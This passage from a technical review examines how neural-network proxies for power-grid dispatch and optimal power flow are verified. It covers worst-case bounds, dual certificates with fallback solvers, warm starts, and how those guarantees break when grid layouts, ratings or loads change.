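| 300 | ±10 | 596,984 | 3.8 million |
| 300 | ±20 | 582,808 | 9.3 million |
| 1,354 | ±20 | 578,732 | 236 million |

The 300-bus rows also show that an unfinished search can miss the worst case. The wider regions contain the entire ±5 per cent region, so their worst case must be at least 651,164 dollars, but the search found less. On the 1,354-bus grid, a gradient search found an extra cost of 571,253 dollars in 76 seconds, and six more hours of solving raised that figure by about 1 per cent.

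For proxies that use projection, it is also useful to know the greatest possible distance between the raw answer and the nearest feasible one. Tekeler (2026), in *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, computed this distance exactly for grids of 3 and 14 buses. For a 37-bus grid, the best result left a gap of 55 per cent between the lower and upper bounds on the distance.

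### Load shedding when a network switches lines

Operators sometimes switch off power lines on hot, windy days to prevent the lines from starting wildfires. Finding the optimal set of lines to switch off takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) therefore trained neural networks to choose the lines. They then asked how much demand could go unserved if an operator followed a network's choices.

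The operator can still adjust the generators after the lines are off, so the worst case has two levels:

$$\max_{x \in X} \; \min_{p} \; \text{unserved demand}$$

The outer level picks demands, fire risks and the weight given to fire risk. The network then chooses the lines, and the inner level redispatches the generators as well as possible. To make this solvable, Chevalier and colleagues replaced the AC equations with looser convex ones and used duality to turn the inner minimisation into a maximisation, which merged the two levels into one problem. A local solver then searched for a bad input.

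Both simplifications can make the result smaller than the true worst case, but never larger. The looser equations allow redispatches that the real grid would not, and a local search can miss a worse input. The method therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case but no upper bound, so it can't prove that a neural network is safe.

With demand between 75 and 125 per cent of nominal, the search took between 1 and 31 seconds, even for networks with almost 10 million weights. When the network's line choices were rounded to on or off and the full AC redispatch was solved, the inputs found by the search left 1.1 to 3.6 times as much demand unserved as the worst of 100 random samples. A hundred samples is a weak comparison, and tens of thousands might have come closer. On the 14-bus grid, the worst input had most active loads at their maximum and most reactive loads at their minimum, a combination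 that an engineer would be unlikely to test. The reactive loads were probably low because lower reactive demand led the network to switch off more lines.

The study doesn't compare the network with optimal switching at the same inputs. Some of the unserved demand may have gone unserved even with optimal switching, so an operator would need that comparison before blaming the network.

### Whether worst cases are too pessimistic

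An operator could object to rejecting a useful proxy because of a worst-case input that will never occur, and the evidence partly supports this. Venzke and colleagues found the worst inputs at the edges of the region, and Zhao and colleagues found that each load was at its minimum or maximum. Real loads respond to the same weather and time of day, so such combinations are extremely unlikely. Some worst inputs may not even have a feasible dispatch, in which case no network could avoid a violation. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies interval bounds to the dispatch problem itself and can flag some of these infeasible inputs.

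Much of this pessimism comes from the choice of region, which the developer can change. The region used by Chen and colleagues already makes the loads move together. Each load is $(a + e_i)$ times its normal value, where $a$ is the common factor and $e_i$ is the load's own variation. The formula is linear, so an extra layer in front of the network can compute the loads from $a$ and the $e_i$. Each of these numbers has its own fixed range, which is the form of region α,β-CROWN requires.

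Large worst-case errors can remain even when the inputs are restricted to a narrower region. On the 300-bus grid, Chen and colleagues found a worst extra cost of 546,038 dollars when no load could differ from its normal value by more than 5 per cent. That is only 16 per cent less than when the common factor could also vary by 5 per cent. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, looked for inputs that cause large errors close to the training data of a network that predicts AC power flows on a 14-bus grid. Changing the voltage at a single bus by 0.04 per unit was enough to meet the study's criterion for a large error. In the 1,354-bus test of Nellikkath and colleagues, an ordinary sample had an imbalance of 24.48 per cent, almost equal to the proved worst case.

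A stronger version of the objection is that a worst case doesn't show how often violations occur. An operator can reasonably accept a rare violation in a risk study, or where a check on each answer would catch it before use. But when dispatches go straight to generators, one realistic input with a large violation is enough to reject the proxy, however rare that input is.

Engineers should therefore weigh ceilings and floors differently in the decision. When a large violation has been found, they can judge whether the grid could ever reach the input that caused it. A large ceiling without such an input may only mean that the proof is weak. On the 793-bus grid, the power design of Giraud and colleagues had no generator power violation in 5,000 tests but a ceiling of 411 MW. Its true worst case could be anywhere between zero and 411 MW, and finding it would take more computing time or tighter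 bounds.

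## Certifying each answer and falling back to a solver

Searching a whole input region for the worst answer can take hours and still leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. Once the actual demand is known, an operator has only one answer to check. Testing it against the limits takes one evaluation of the constraints. Testing its cost is harder, because finding the optimum means solving the problem the proxy was meant to avoid. A dual bound, a lower limit on the best possible cost, can be used instead of the optimum. If an answer costs 2 per cent more than the bound, it costs at most 2 per cent more than the optimum.

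Physical limits have to be checked before cost, because an infeasible answer can still score very well on cost. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* tested GridSFM, a Microsoft network that predicts AC-OPF solutions for many different grids. After extra training on 100 cases from a synthetic Texas grid, its median cost difference from the solver was 0.44 per cent. But 24 per cent of its answers overloaded a line, and the median answer had a power mismatch of 89 MW at its worst bus.

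### Replacing constraints with prices

For a linear problem, a lower bound comes from replacing some of the constraints with prices. Take the three-generator grid at a demand $D$ of 180 MW, and drop the power balance and the line limit. In their place, add $\lambda$ dollars to the cost for each megawatt of missing supply and $\mu \ge 0$ dollars for each megawatt on the line above 145 MW:

$$10p_1 + 20p_2 + 50p_3 + \lambda\,(D - p_1 - p_2 - p_3) + \mu\,(p_1 + p_2 - 145)$$

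For a feasible dispatch, the $\lambda$ term is zero and the $\mu$ term is zero or negative, so this adjusted cost is never above the real one. The lowest adjusted cost over all outputs within the generators' ranges therefore cannot exceed the optimal cost. This holds for any $\lambda$ and any $\mu \ge 0$.

The adjusted problem is easy because nothing links the generators any more. Each one runs at full output if its adjusted cost per megawatt is negative and at zero if it is positive. The table shows the result for $\lambda = 50$ and $\mu = 28$.

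| Generator | Adjusted cost per MW (dollars) | Output (MW) | Contribution (dollars an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 50 + 28 = −12 | 100 | −1,200 |
| 2 | 20 − 50 + 28 = −2 | 80 | −160 |
| 3 | 50 − 50 = 0 | any | 0 |

The terms that do not depend on the outputs total $50 \times 180 - 28 \times 145 = 4{,}940$. Adding the contributions gives a lower bound of 3,580 dollars an hour.

Finding the prices with the highest bound is a linear program too, called the dual problem:

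$$\max \; \lambda D - 145\mu - 100z_1 - 80z_2 - 60z_3$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad z_1 \ge \lambda - \mu - 10, \quad z_2 \ge \lambda - \mu - 20, \quad z_3 \ge \lambda - 50, \quad \mu, z \ge 0$$

Here $z_i$ is the profit that generator $i$ makes on each megawatt at these prices. The best bound is 3,650 dollars, reached at $\lambda = 50$ and $\mu = 30$, and it equals the optimal cost. Linear-programming duality guarantees this match whenever the original problem has an optimal answer. One more megawatt of demand costs $\lambda = 50$ dollars because only generator 3 can serve it, and one more megawatt of line capacity saves $\mu = 30$ dollars because generator 2 can then replace generator 3.

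### A second network that predicts the prices

A dual proxy is a network that predicts $\lambda$ and $\mu$. Its last layer keeps $\mu$ from going negative, and a formula supplies the remaining variables:

$$z_i = \max(0, \; \lambda - a_i\mu - c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the generator's cost per megawatt and $a_i$ is 1 for the two generators behind the line and 0 for the third. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024), in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, call this step dual completion and prove that it yields the highest bound available for the predicted prices. A formula this simple exists whenever every variable has a finite lower and upper limit, as physical quantities nearly always do. On linear and nonlinear convex problems, their bounds were on average within 0.5 per cent of the optimum.

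A poor prediction lowers the bound but cannot make it invalid. For example, predicting prices of zero gives a bound of zero, which is valid but useless.

For the predicted prices of 50 and 28, $z$ is (12, 2, 0) and the bound is 3,580 dollars. The projected dispatch (75, 70, 35) costs 3,900 dollars, so its certified gap is

$$\frac{3{,}900 - 3{,}580}{3{,}580} = 8.9\%$$

The true gap is 6.8 per cent, but the operator can't know that without solving the problem. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, the case goes to the fallback solver, which returns (100, 45, 35).

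The check can also reject good answers. The dispatch (99.5, 45.5, 35) costs 3,655 dollars, only 0.14 per cent above the optimum. Its certified gap against the bound of 3,580 is 2.1 per cent, so the solver has to solve that case too. Weak bounds therefore add solver time, but they never cause a bad answer to be accepted. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) uses a statistical method, calibrated on earlier cases, to obtain smaller gaps from primal and dual proxies. These gaps hold with a chosen probability instead of with certainty.

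A dual bound can also show that limits are violated or cannot be met. The unrepaired prediction (70, 65, 15) costs 2,750 dollars, which is less than the bound, so it must violate a limit. At a demand of 210 MW, prices of 141 and 121 give a bound of 5,605 dollars. Running all three generators at full output would cost only 5,600 dollars, so no dispatch can satisfy the hard limits at that demand.

### The self-certifying proxy

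Klamkin and colleagues built a hybrid solver for economic dispatch from two such networks. The first predicts a dispatch, which the hybrid solver repairs with E2ELR's proportional formula, and the second predicts prices. If the certified gap is within the operator's tolerance, the hybrid solver returns the repaired dispatch. Otherwise it calls HiGHS, an open-source solver. The cost of a returned dispatch therefore never exceeds the optimum by more than the tolerance. An operator can change the tolerance without retraining the networks, and doesn't need the worst-case cost proofs that remained unfinished on the 1,354-bus grid.

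The researchers trained both networks together and compared two losses. One is the average certified gap. The other counts only the part of each gap $\Gamma_i$ above a target $\epsilon$ of 1 per cent:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(0, \; \Gamma_i - \epsilon)$$

This second loss concentrates training on the cases that would otherwise go to the solver. Neither loss needs solved examples, because the gap measures how good the answers are. Each of the 5,000 training passes could therefore use 20,480 new demand cases. Training took 28 minutes on the smallest grid and 70 minutes on the largest.

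The test batch had 240,000 cases, the number needed to study one day in hourly steps under 10,000 scenarios. The table shows the speed-up over the solver alone, averaged over training runs with different starting weights.

| Buses | Loss | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | Average gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 | Gap above 1% | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
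| 2,869 | Average gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 | Gap above 1% | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | Average gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 | Gap above 1% | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

On the largest grid, the solver took 711 seconds for the batch and the networks took 0.64 seconds, a ratio of about 1,110. The speed-up at a 2 per cent tolerance was 1,113, nearly the same as this ratio, which leaves almost no time for solver calls. At a 1 per cent tolerance, there is time for about 40 average solves out of 240,000. At a 0.5 per cent tolerance with the average-gap loss, roughly 1 per cent of the cases needed the solver.

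The second loss reduces failures at its target tolerance but lowers accuracy at tighter ones. On the 1,354-bus grid, its speed-up at 0.5 per cent was only 1.9, which means about half the cases went to the solver. An operator should therefore choose a tolerance before training.

Klamkin and colleagues gave the conventional solver several advantages. It started without line limits and added only those its answer violated, which made it about 15, 45 and 250 times faster on the three grids than a standard formulation. They solved the cases individually, left out the time to build each model, and calculated how long the batch would take if 24 processors shared the work perfectly. The networks' time, however, includes moving data to and from the graphics processor.

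Other choices favoured the networks. The networks ran on an H200, a high-end graphics processor. The solver also started each case with an empty list of line limits, although cases with similar demand probably need many of the same limits. Reusing the list could reduce the speed-up, but probably not from 1,000 times to 10 times.

### Overloads that a cost certificate lets through

The line limits in this formulation are soft, so the certified cost includes a charge for overloads. The charge appears to be MISO's 1,500 dollars per megawatt, entered as 150,000 dollars per 100 MW. At that rate, a dispatch that costs 2 million dollars an hour can include about 27 MW of overload and still be certified at a tolerance of 2 per cent.

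An operator who needs the line limits to hold has to read off the overflow $\xi_e$ of each line separately. The proxy already computes these numbers to work out the cost, so the extra check takes almost no time. The rule for accepting an answer then becomes

$$\Gamma \le 2\% \quad \text{and} \quad \max_e \; \xi_e \le 0.01 \text{ MW}$$

A case that fails either test goes to the solver, which overloads a line only when it has no cheaper alternative. Klamkin and colleagues do not report how many accepted dispatches overloaded a line, so the speed-ups in the table may not hold on a congested grid once the second test is applied.

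The soft limit allows unlimited overflow at a charge of 1,500 dollars per megawatt, so a line price above that charge would make the bound invalid. The dual proxy therefore keeps its line prices at or below 1,500 dollars per megawatt.

### Bounds for AC-OPF

AC-OPF is non-convex, so even the best prices may give a lower bound that falls short of the optimal cost. Van Hentenryck instead describes dual proxies for a convex relaxation of the problem. Every AC-feasible answer also satisfies the relaxation, so a lower bound on the relaxed cost is also a lower bound on the AC cost. Klamkin and colleagues point out that all the variables in PGLearn's formulations have finite limits, which makes it easy to turn a prediction into a valid bound.

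However, training cannot remove the difference between the relaxation and the original problem. If the relaxed optimum is 3 per cent cheaper than the AC optimum, even a perfect dispatch with perfect prices fails a 2 per cent tolerance, and every such case goes to the solver. The AC solver usually guarantees only a local optimum, so its answer may fail the tolerance too.

### When the solver misses the deadline

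The average time per case matters most in a study with thousands of cases, but a controller that has to act at a fixed moment depends on the slowest case. Suppose a proxy takes 1 millisecond, its fallback solver takes 400, and 1 per cent of the answers fail the check. The average is 5 milliseconds, 80 times faster than the solver alone. But a vehicle that replans every 100 milliseconds would miss its deadline about once every ten seconds, and those late plans would take 401 milliseconds, slightly longer than without the proxy.

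For DC dispatch, a fallback solver can usually meet the deadline. An average solve on the 9,241-bus grid took about 0.07 seconds, and the market allows minutes. But the N-1 problem takes a specialised solver 2 hours and 40 minutes, which is too long for a fallback in a five-minute market.

A controller may still fail when the 99th percentile of its computing time is below the deadline. *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* (2026) tested drone controllers that had 16.67 milliseconds for each step. The 99th percentile of their computing time was within that limit, yet some trials ended early because two steps in a row overran. At 60 steps a second, an average of 36 steps a minute are slower than the 99th percentile.

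Stopping a solver early limits its run time but can make its answer worse. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), a planner for cars had to produce a plan every 100 milliseconds. Limiting the solver to 90 milliseconds cut the longest solve from 5.74 seconds to 104 milliseconds, which was still just over the deadline because the solver stops only between iterations. About 12 per cent of the solves hit the limit and returned the best plan found so far. The first step of these interrupted plans differed from the motion that the vehicle model allows. The median error was below a millimetre, but 5 per cent of the errors were above 20 centimetres and the worst was 15.5 metres. An interrupted solver's answer therefore needs the same check as a proxy's.

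### Fallbacks that need no solver

A fallback method must run in a short, predictable time. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026), a simple feedback formula replaced the solver's answer when the solver ran out of iterations or reported an infeasible problem. The formula was used in 2.4 to 5.5 per cent of calls when the iteration limit was matched to the deadline, compared with 2.0 to 11.5 per cent without a limit. Matching the limit to the deadline also slightly reduced the tracking error. These results come from one abrupt manoeuvre, and a feedback formula does not by itself keep a vehicle away from obstacles.

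*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) uses the previous plan as the fallback. At every step, the network proposes a complete plan, and the controller simulates it once on the vehicle's model to check whether it satisfies all the limits. If it does, and its objective value is lower than the old plan's, the controller follows the new plan. Otherwise, it continues with the old one. Each plan must end in a region where a known control rule can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, so the controller can always extend the old plan by one more step.

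The method guarantees that the vehicle stays within the limits, however inaccurate the network is, provided that the first plan is safe and the model of the vehicle is exact. In simulations of a quadcopter near a wall, the network alone kept to the limits in 84.8 per cent of flights. With the check, all flights kept to the limits, and the quadcopter fell back to the old plan in 8 per cent of the steps. The network and the check together took 0.2 milliseconds, while solving the planning problem took more than 1.5 seconds.

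A dispatch from five minutes ago can't serve as a fallback in the same way, because demand has changed. A linear decision rule can provide a fallback dispatch instead. For the three-generator grid at 180 MW, the rule's dispatch costs 20.5 per cent more than the optimum, but it is feasible and available immediately if the solver runs out of time.

The dual check was used in control before it was used in dispatch. *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks* (2019) trained a primal and a dual network and called a backup controller when an answer was infeasible or its certified gap was too large. With enough training samples, the method guarantees with high confidence that the backup's share of calls stays below a chosen level. The paper doesn't specify which backup to use. An earlier version, *Safe and Near-Optimal Policy Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2019), treats this as a minor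 issue because backup controllers are usually available, but a slow solver used as the backup could still miss the deadline.

### Warm starts

With a warm start, the solver runs every time, starting from the network's answer. If it converges, the final answer meets the solver's tolerance however bad the prediction was, but a bad prediction can slow the solver or stop it from converging.

Most AC-OPF solvers use an interior-point method, which stays strictly inside the limits while it searches. For each limit, it adds a term $-\tau \log s$ to the objective, where $s$ is the distance to the limit, and reduces $\tau$ step by step towards zero. An accurate prediction is an awkward starting point because some of these distances are zero at the optimum, where the added term is infinite. The solver also updates a Lagrange multiplier for each limit, aiming to keep the product of distance and multiplier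 equal to $\tau$, so a start very close to a limit needs a multiplier near $\tau/s$.

Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose (2026), in *WARP*, measured this on the 118-bus grid. Earlier studies had reported 30 to 46 per cent fewer iterations, but compared with a start where every voltage magnitude is 1 and every angle 0. IPOPT's own default is the midpoint between each variable's limits. Compared with a midpoint start, none of eight ways of using a network's predictions reduced the number of iterations. Even the exact optimum did not help without the prices:

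| Starting point for IPOPT | Average iterations |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of the limits | 22.6 |
| Exact optimum, no prices | 23.7 |
| Exact optimum with all prices and the final $\tau$ | 3.3 |
| All of these predicted by a network | 5.4 |

The 76 per cent reduction in the last row is in iterations, not running time, and comes from a single grid. In *Not All Warm Starts Help*, Taheri and Molzahn (2026) measured running times on 19 grids of up to 30,000 buses. They restarted IPOPT from its own solution, which is equivalent to a perfect prediction. With the complete solution and the matching prices, the median time fell by 48 per cent. Of 14 combinations that supplied only part of the solution with the corresponding prices, 12 made the solver slower than it was with no prediction.

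The speed-up from GridSFM depends heavily on which starting point it is compared with. *GridSFM* (2026) reports that, after extra training, the network made the solver 7 times faster on a 10,000-bus grid than a flat start did. Starting from a DC-OPF solution, which needs no neural network, made it 2.7 times faster. Without the extra training, the solver never converged on that grid when started from the network's predictions. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* found smaller speed-ups with a network trained on 1,000 cases per grid. They were 1.55 times on a South Carolina grid and 1.12 times on the Texas grid, compared with 1.48 and 1.17 times for DC-OPF starts. One warm-started solve on the Texas grid took 160 seconds, exceeding its 120-second limit. When both the warm and the cold start converged, they reached the same cost.

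### Learned constraints inside a solver

A network can also replace only the part of the problem that slows the solver down. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, recommend this when a relationship has no known formula or one that a solver can't easily handle. The solver treats the trained network as an ordinary constraint and enforces all the other limits exactly. The learned constraint is still approximate, and because the solver looks for the best objective value, it tends to find inputs where the network's predictions are too optimistic.

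*Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* tested two neural networks with a solver that scheduled electric cars and heat pumps for a day on a low-voltage grid in Cyprus with 85 households. A neural network with 20 ReLU units predicted the voltage at every bus, and one with 5 units predicted only the lowest voltage. The solver took 2.4 to 18.7 seconds with the first and 0.5 to 1.2 seconds with the second, compared with 39 to 313 seconds for the full nonlinear problem. But a conventional convex relaxation took 1.2 to 2.1 seconds and was exact in these cases.

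The solver found the global optimum to within 1 per cent, but only for the problem with the learned voltages. A power flow calculation on the resulting schedules showed four voltage violations with the larger network and three with the smaller one, all within 0.001 per unit of the apparent limit of 0.95. Tightening the limit by the network's largest observed error, about 0.004 per unit for the smaller network, would probably have removed them, but guaranteeing this would require a proved bound on the error. The method also leaves out line and transformer limits.

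*Learning efficient representations of complex constraints for scalable optimization* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces difficult constraints with a polytope, a region with flat sides. The paper tests this on a transmission grid that supplies many local networks. For each local network, a few dozen linear limits on the power it exchanges with the main grid replaced thousands of nonlinear constraints. In the largest case, the number of constraints fell from 715,055 to 2,239 and the solving time fell from 1,476 seconds to 0.23 seconds.

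A weight in the training controls the trade-off between keeping the polytope inside the true region and covering all of that region. With most of the weight on staying inside, every measured violation was below $10^{-8}$, and the cost averaged 0.07 per cent above the full solver's. The violations appear to be squared and relative to the local network's power, so $10^{-8}$ would mean at most 0.01 MW for a network of 100 MW. With a more even weighting, two cases came out cheaper than the full solution and had larger violations. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in the sampled directions do not certify that the polytope lies inside the true region. The solver's answer therefore still needs a check against the original constraints.

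The arrangements differ in what they guarantee for a single answer:

| Arrangement | Limits | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate with fallback solver | Hard limits hold; soft limits need a separate check | Within the chosen tolerance | Up to the solver's longest time, plus the proxy's |
| Previous safe plan as fallback | All limits in the model hold | No worse than continuing the old plan | Short and predictable |
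| Warm start | Hold to the solver's tolerance if it converges | Same guarantee as the solver | No fixed maximum |
| Learned constraint inside a solver | Learned limits hold approximately, the others to the solver's tolerance | Optimal only for the approximate problem, if the solver finds its global optimum | Depends on the size of the simplified problem |

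## Putting a network into service and keeping its checks valid

A test or proof for a proxy holds only for the grid layout, limits, costs and input region used in it. Operators routinely change these conditions when they take lines out for maintenance, lower ratings on hot days or shut generators down. A proxy in service therefore needs further checks to show whether the original test or proof still applies.

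### What ends a guarantee

| Change | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demand leaves the input region | A load, or the total, lies outside its stated range | Reject the input and call the solver; if this recurs, widen the region, retrain and repeat the proof |
| A line or generator goes out of service, or a new one comes in | Switch positions differ from the layout in the specification | Call the solver until a retrained proxy has passed its tests on the new layout |
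| Costs change | The certified gap grows | Call the solver for answers above the tolerance, and retrain |
| Ratings change | Current limits differ from those in the specification | Check every answer against the current limits, and repeat any proof |
| Measurements are wrong | Readings contradict each other | Correct the readings first, since a solver would receive the same wrong data |
| The grid model is wrong | Measured line flows differ from computed ones | Correct the model, then retrain, retest and repeat the proof |

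On the three-generator grid, the hand-built network returns (100, 45, 35) for a demand of 180 MW. If generator 2's cost triples to 60 dollars per megawatt-hour, this dispatch stays feasible but costs 5,450 dollars an hour, 4.8 per cent above the new optimum of 5,200. The old dual prices of 50 and 30 still give a valid lower bound, but only of 3,650 dollars an hour. The certified gap is therefore 49 per cent, so the case goes to the solver.

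A check can also be out of date. If hot weather lowers the line's rating from 145 to 135 MW, the same dispatch overloads it by 10 MW, but a check that still uses the old rating accepts the dispatch.

Wrong measurements are harder to catch. If the meters read 170 MW when demand is 180 MW, the network returns (100, 45, 25). That dispatch satisfies every limit for the measured demand but leaves the grid 10 MW short. The fallback solver would return the same answer. Only a comparison with other measurements, such as line flows and voltages, can expose the error.

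The share of answers that fail their check is a useful warning sign. If 1 per cent normally fail, an operator who dispatches every five minutes can expect about three failures a day. If failures were independent, ten or more would occur on fewer than one day in a thousand. In practice failures cluster, so the operator should set the alarm level from past records.

### Lines removed, added or lengthened

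*Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) reports the broadest test of changed layouts. They tested three grid foundation models, which are networks trained on many grids so that they can also serve new ones. GENCO computed power flows, while LUMINA and GridSFM predicted AC-OPF dispatches. They also ran the DC approximation on the same cases, because a useful network should at least be more accurate than that.

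| Network | Grid | After removing lines | After adding a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENCO, with extra training on this grid | 118 buses | Power mismatch up to 5.5 times larger | Up to 20 times larger |
| LUMINA | 118 buses | Dispatch error up to 3.5 times larger | As large as that of DC-OPF |
| GridSFM | 2,000 buses | Reactive power violation below 10% of the generators' range | Up to 482% of the range |

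With extra training on the 118-bus grid, GENCO remained more accurate than the DC approximation in all these cases, but without that training it was less accurate than the approximation in every case. GridSFM's worst result came after a short, heavily loaded line was added. A generator with a reactive range of 100 Mvar would have exceeded its limit by 482 Mvar, but the error in generation cost was only 1.1 per cent, so a check of cost alone would have missed the violation.

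Added lines probably cause more trouble because the training data contain, at most, removed ones. In the DC approximation, the voltage angles $\theta$ solve $B\theta = p$, where the matrix $B$ describes the lines and $p$ is the power entering at each bus. Adding a line changes the matrix to

$$B_+ = B_0 + b\,aa^\top$$

where $b > 0$ measures how easily the line carries power and $a$ marks its two ends. Removing a line subtracts such a term. Every outage matrix is therefore "smaller" than $B_0$ in the sense that the difference has no negative eigenvalues, and so is every average of outage matrices. The matrix with the added line lies outside everything that the training examples span, and the network has to extrapolate. Jolotia and Pareek caution that this DC argument is only indicative for AC problems.

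They also multiplied the length of 12 lines on the 118-bus grid, which can represent wrong line data in the grid model. At the original length, GENCO's angle error was 7.6 times smaller than that of the DC approximation. The two errors were about equal at five times the length, and at ten times GENCO's error was 16.3 degrees, more than twice that of the DC approximation. LUMINA was five times more accurate than DC-OPF at the original length but 1.8 times less accurate at six times the length.

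LUMINA doesn't receive the lines' resistance or reactance as inputs, so its answer stayed the same when the correct answer changed. Its power mismatch was 136 MW at every line length, so an alarm triggered by a rising mismatch would never have gone off. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 MW would have rejected LUMINA's answers even on the original grid.

Giving a network the new grid layout as an input does not always keep it accurate. In *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026), a graph network for power flow received the updated grid data after one- and two-line outages, but its errors still grew 10- to 100-fold, as much as those of networks given no information about the outage. In Chen and colleagues' framework for restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF, a layout change affects the network's input only through the DC solver's answer, so the network only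 has to generalise from one DC answer to another.

### A network built from solver steps

Loop-OPF, by Chehade and Zhu, uses the grid data directly in every layer. Each layer performs one step of a conventional method for DC-OPF. It compares total generation with demand and each line flow with its limit, adjusts a charge for each, and moves the generators in response. For linear costs and one direction of flow, the step is

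$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \sigma\Big(\sum_i p_i - \sum_i d_i\Big), \qquad \nu_e \leftarrow \max\big(0, \; \nu_e + \sigma\,(f_e - \bar{f}_e)\big)$$

$$p_i \leftarrow \text{clip}\Big(p_i - \tau\,\big(c_i + \lambda + \sum_e S_{ei}\,\nu_e\big)\Big)$$

where $c_i$ is the generator's cost and "clip" keeps its output in range. The charge $\lambda$ rises when there is too much generation and falls when there is too little, while $\nu_e$ rises when line $e$ carries too much. Training sets only two numbers for each grid, which determine the step sizes $\sigma$ and $\tau$. When a line fails, the operator replaces the matrix $S$ and leaves those numbers alone. If the steps converge, the result is the optimum for the new layout.

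Chehade and Zhu compared Loop-OPF with two ordinary networks that also received the layout. All three trained on 22 line outages and 22 generator outages per grid, and were tested on 14 other outages and on cases without an outage. The table gives the worst line overload in each case, averaged over 2,000 cases, as a percentage of the line's rating.

| Buses | Dense network | Graph network | Loop-OPF |
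|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.9 | 6.2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,354 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 2,869 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 9,241 | 2.5 | 17.6 | 0.35 |

The 2,869-bus grid has little congestion, so it is a weak test. On the 1,354-bus grid, Loop-OPF had not finished converging. In a separate test on that grid without outages, the violation fell from 4.09 MW after 2,400 steps to 0.004 MW after 10,000, so an operator with more time can get a more accurate answer.

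A second test on the 300-bus grid required a single dispatch that would survive any of 32 line outages. Loop-OPF's dispatches were secure in all 2,000 cases, while those of two ordinary networks were secure in 1.4 and 15.7 per cent. These results favour using a solver's steps when the layout changes often, though this makes Loop-OPF closer to a tuned solver than to a network that has memorised answers.

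### Loads beyond the training range

On the 2,000-bus grid, AC-OPF has no solution once demand exceeds about 1.31 times its normal level. LUMINA was trained on demands up to 1.01 times normal, and GridSFM on demands up to 1.20 times. LUMINA's dispatch error was 2.5 times smaller than DC-OPF's at normal demand, but 16 times larger at the 1.31 limit. At 90 per cent of this limit and above, no power flow based on LUMINA's answers converged. GridSFM stayed more accurate than DC-OPF up to the limit.

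GridSFM also returned dispatches for demands 10 per cent above the limit, where no feasible answer exists. The power flow still converged for 60 per cent of these dispatches. Jolotia and Pareek did not enforce reactive limits in that calculation, and the average violation of those limits was 67 per cent of the generators' range.

Similarity to the training grids was also a poor guide to accuracy. Jolotia and Pareek compared unseen grids with the training grids on five properties, including size and the number of loops. On one grid that fell within the training range on all five, LUMINA's dispatch error was 17 times that of DC-OPF.

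### Retraining after a change

Van Hentenryck reports that the economic dispatch proxy E2ELR trains from scratch in 19 to 53 minutes, depending on the grid. Retraining from the old weights might take less time. Loop-OPF took 8.7 to 40.3 hours to train, but doesn't need retraining for each outage.

An unplanned outage could therefore take E2ELR out of service for up to an hour, or about eleven dispatches. A solver that takes 4.7 seconds can produce those dispatches, but a risk study with a thousand scenarios would have to wait until E2ELR is back. Training a separate proxy in advance for every possible outage is impractical. The 6,470-bus French grid has 9,005 lines and transformers, and training for 21 minutes on each outage would take 131 days on one graphics processor. Planned maintenance is easier because the operator knows the layout days ahead and can train for it overnight.

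More data from the old layout are a poor substitute for data from the new one. GENCO's developers released versions trained on between 1,000 and 250,000 solved cases of the 118-bus grid. Jolotia and Pareek found that the error on the original grid kept falling as the number of cases grew. With a line added, the error stopped falling after 10,000 cases, and at 250,000 it was still more than ten times the error on the original grid.

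New weights also invalidate earlier tests and any proof about the old weights. A guarantee that comes from a formula, such as E2ELR's power balance, still holds, as does a dual bound computed from current data. Methods with such guarantees can return to service soonest, because the developer only has to remeasure their cost and soft-limit violations. Khandelwal and colleagues call formal verification a primary barrier to deployment, but they did not formally verify their narrow networks and leave changed layouts to future work.

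### Uses with different consequences

Van Hentenryck describes a dashboard for real-time risk analysis, in which a proxy dispatches many simulated versions of the next day. The dashboard would show the risks for single assets, the whole system and its finances.

Running more scenarios reduces the sampling error but not the proxy's bias. If the true chance of an overload is 1 per cent and the proxy raises a false alarm in another 2 per cent of scenarios, the dashboard will show about 3 per cent however many scenarios it runs. Solving the flagged scenarios again with a conventional solver removes the false alarms. To look for missed overloads, the operator also has to solve a random sample of the unflagged scenarios. If a sample of 300 contains no overload, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the proxy misses overloads in at most 1 per cent of unflagged scenarios. At 15 minutes per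 scenario, solving the sample takes 75 hours on one processor or 45 minutes on a hundred.

IBM Research's *From vision to reality* recommends a similar workflow for GENCO. The network evaluates most scenarios, checks of power balance and limits flag the suspect or critical ones, and a conventional solver recomputes those. IBM Research gives a speed-up of up to 30 times for power flow. If the solver has to repeat 5 per cent of the cases, the speed-up falls to 12 times, and at 50 per cent it is less than 2. A layout change that makes many answers fail the checks would therefore remove most of the time saving, but the results would remain sound.

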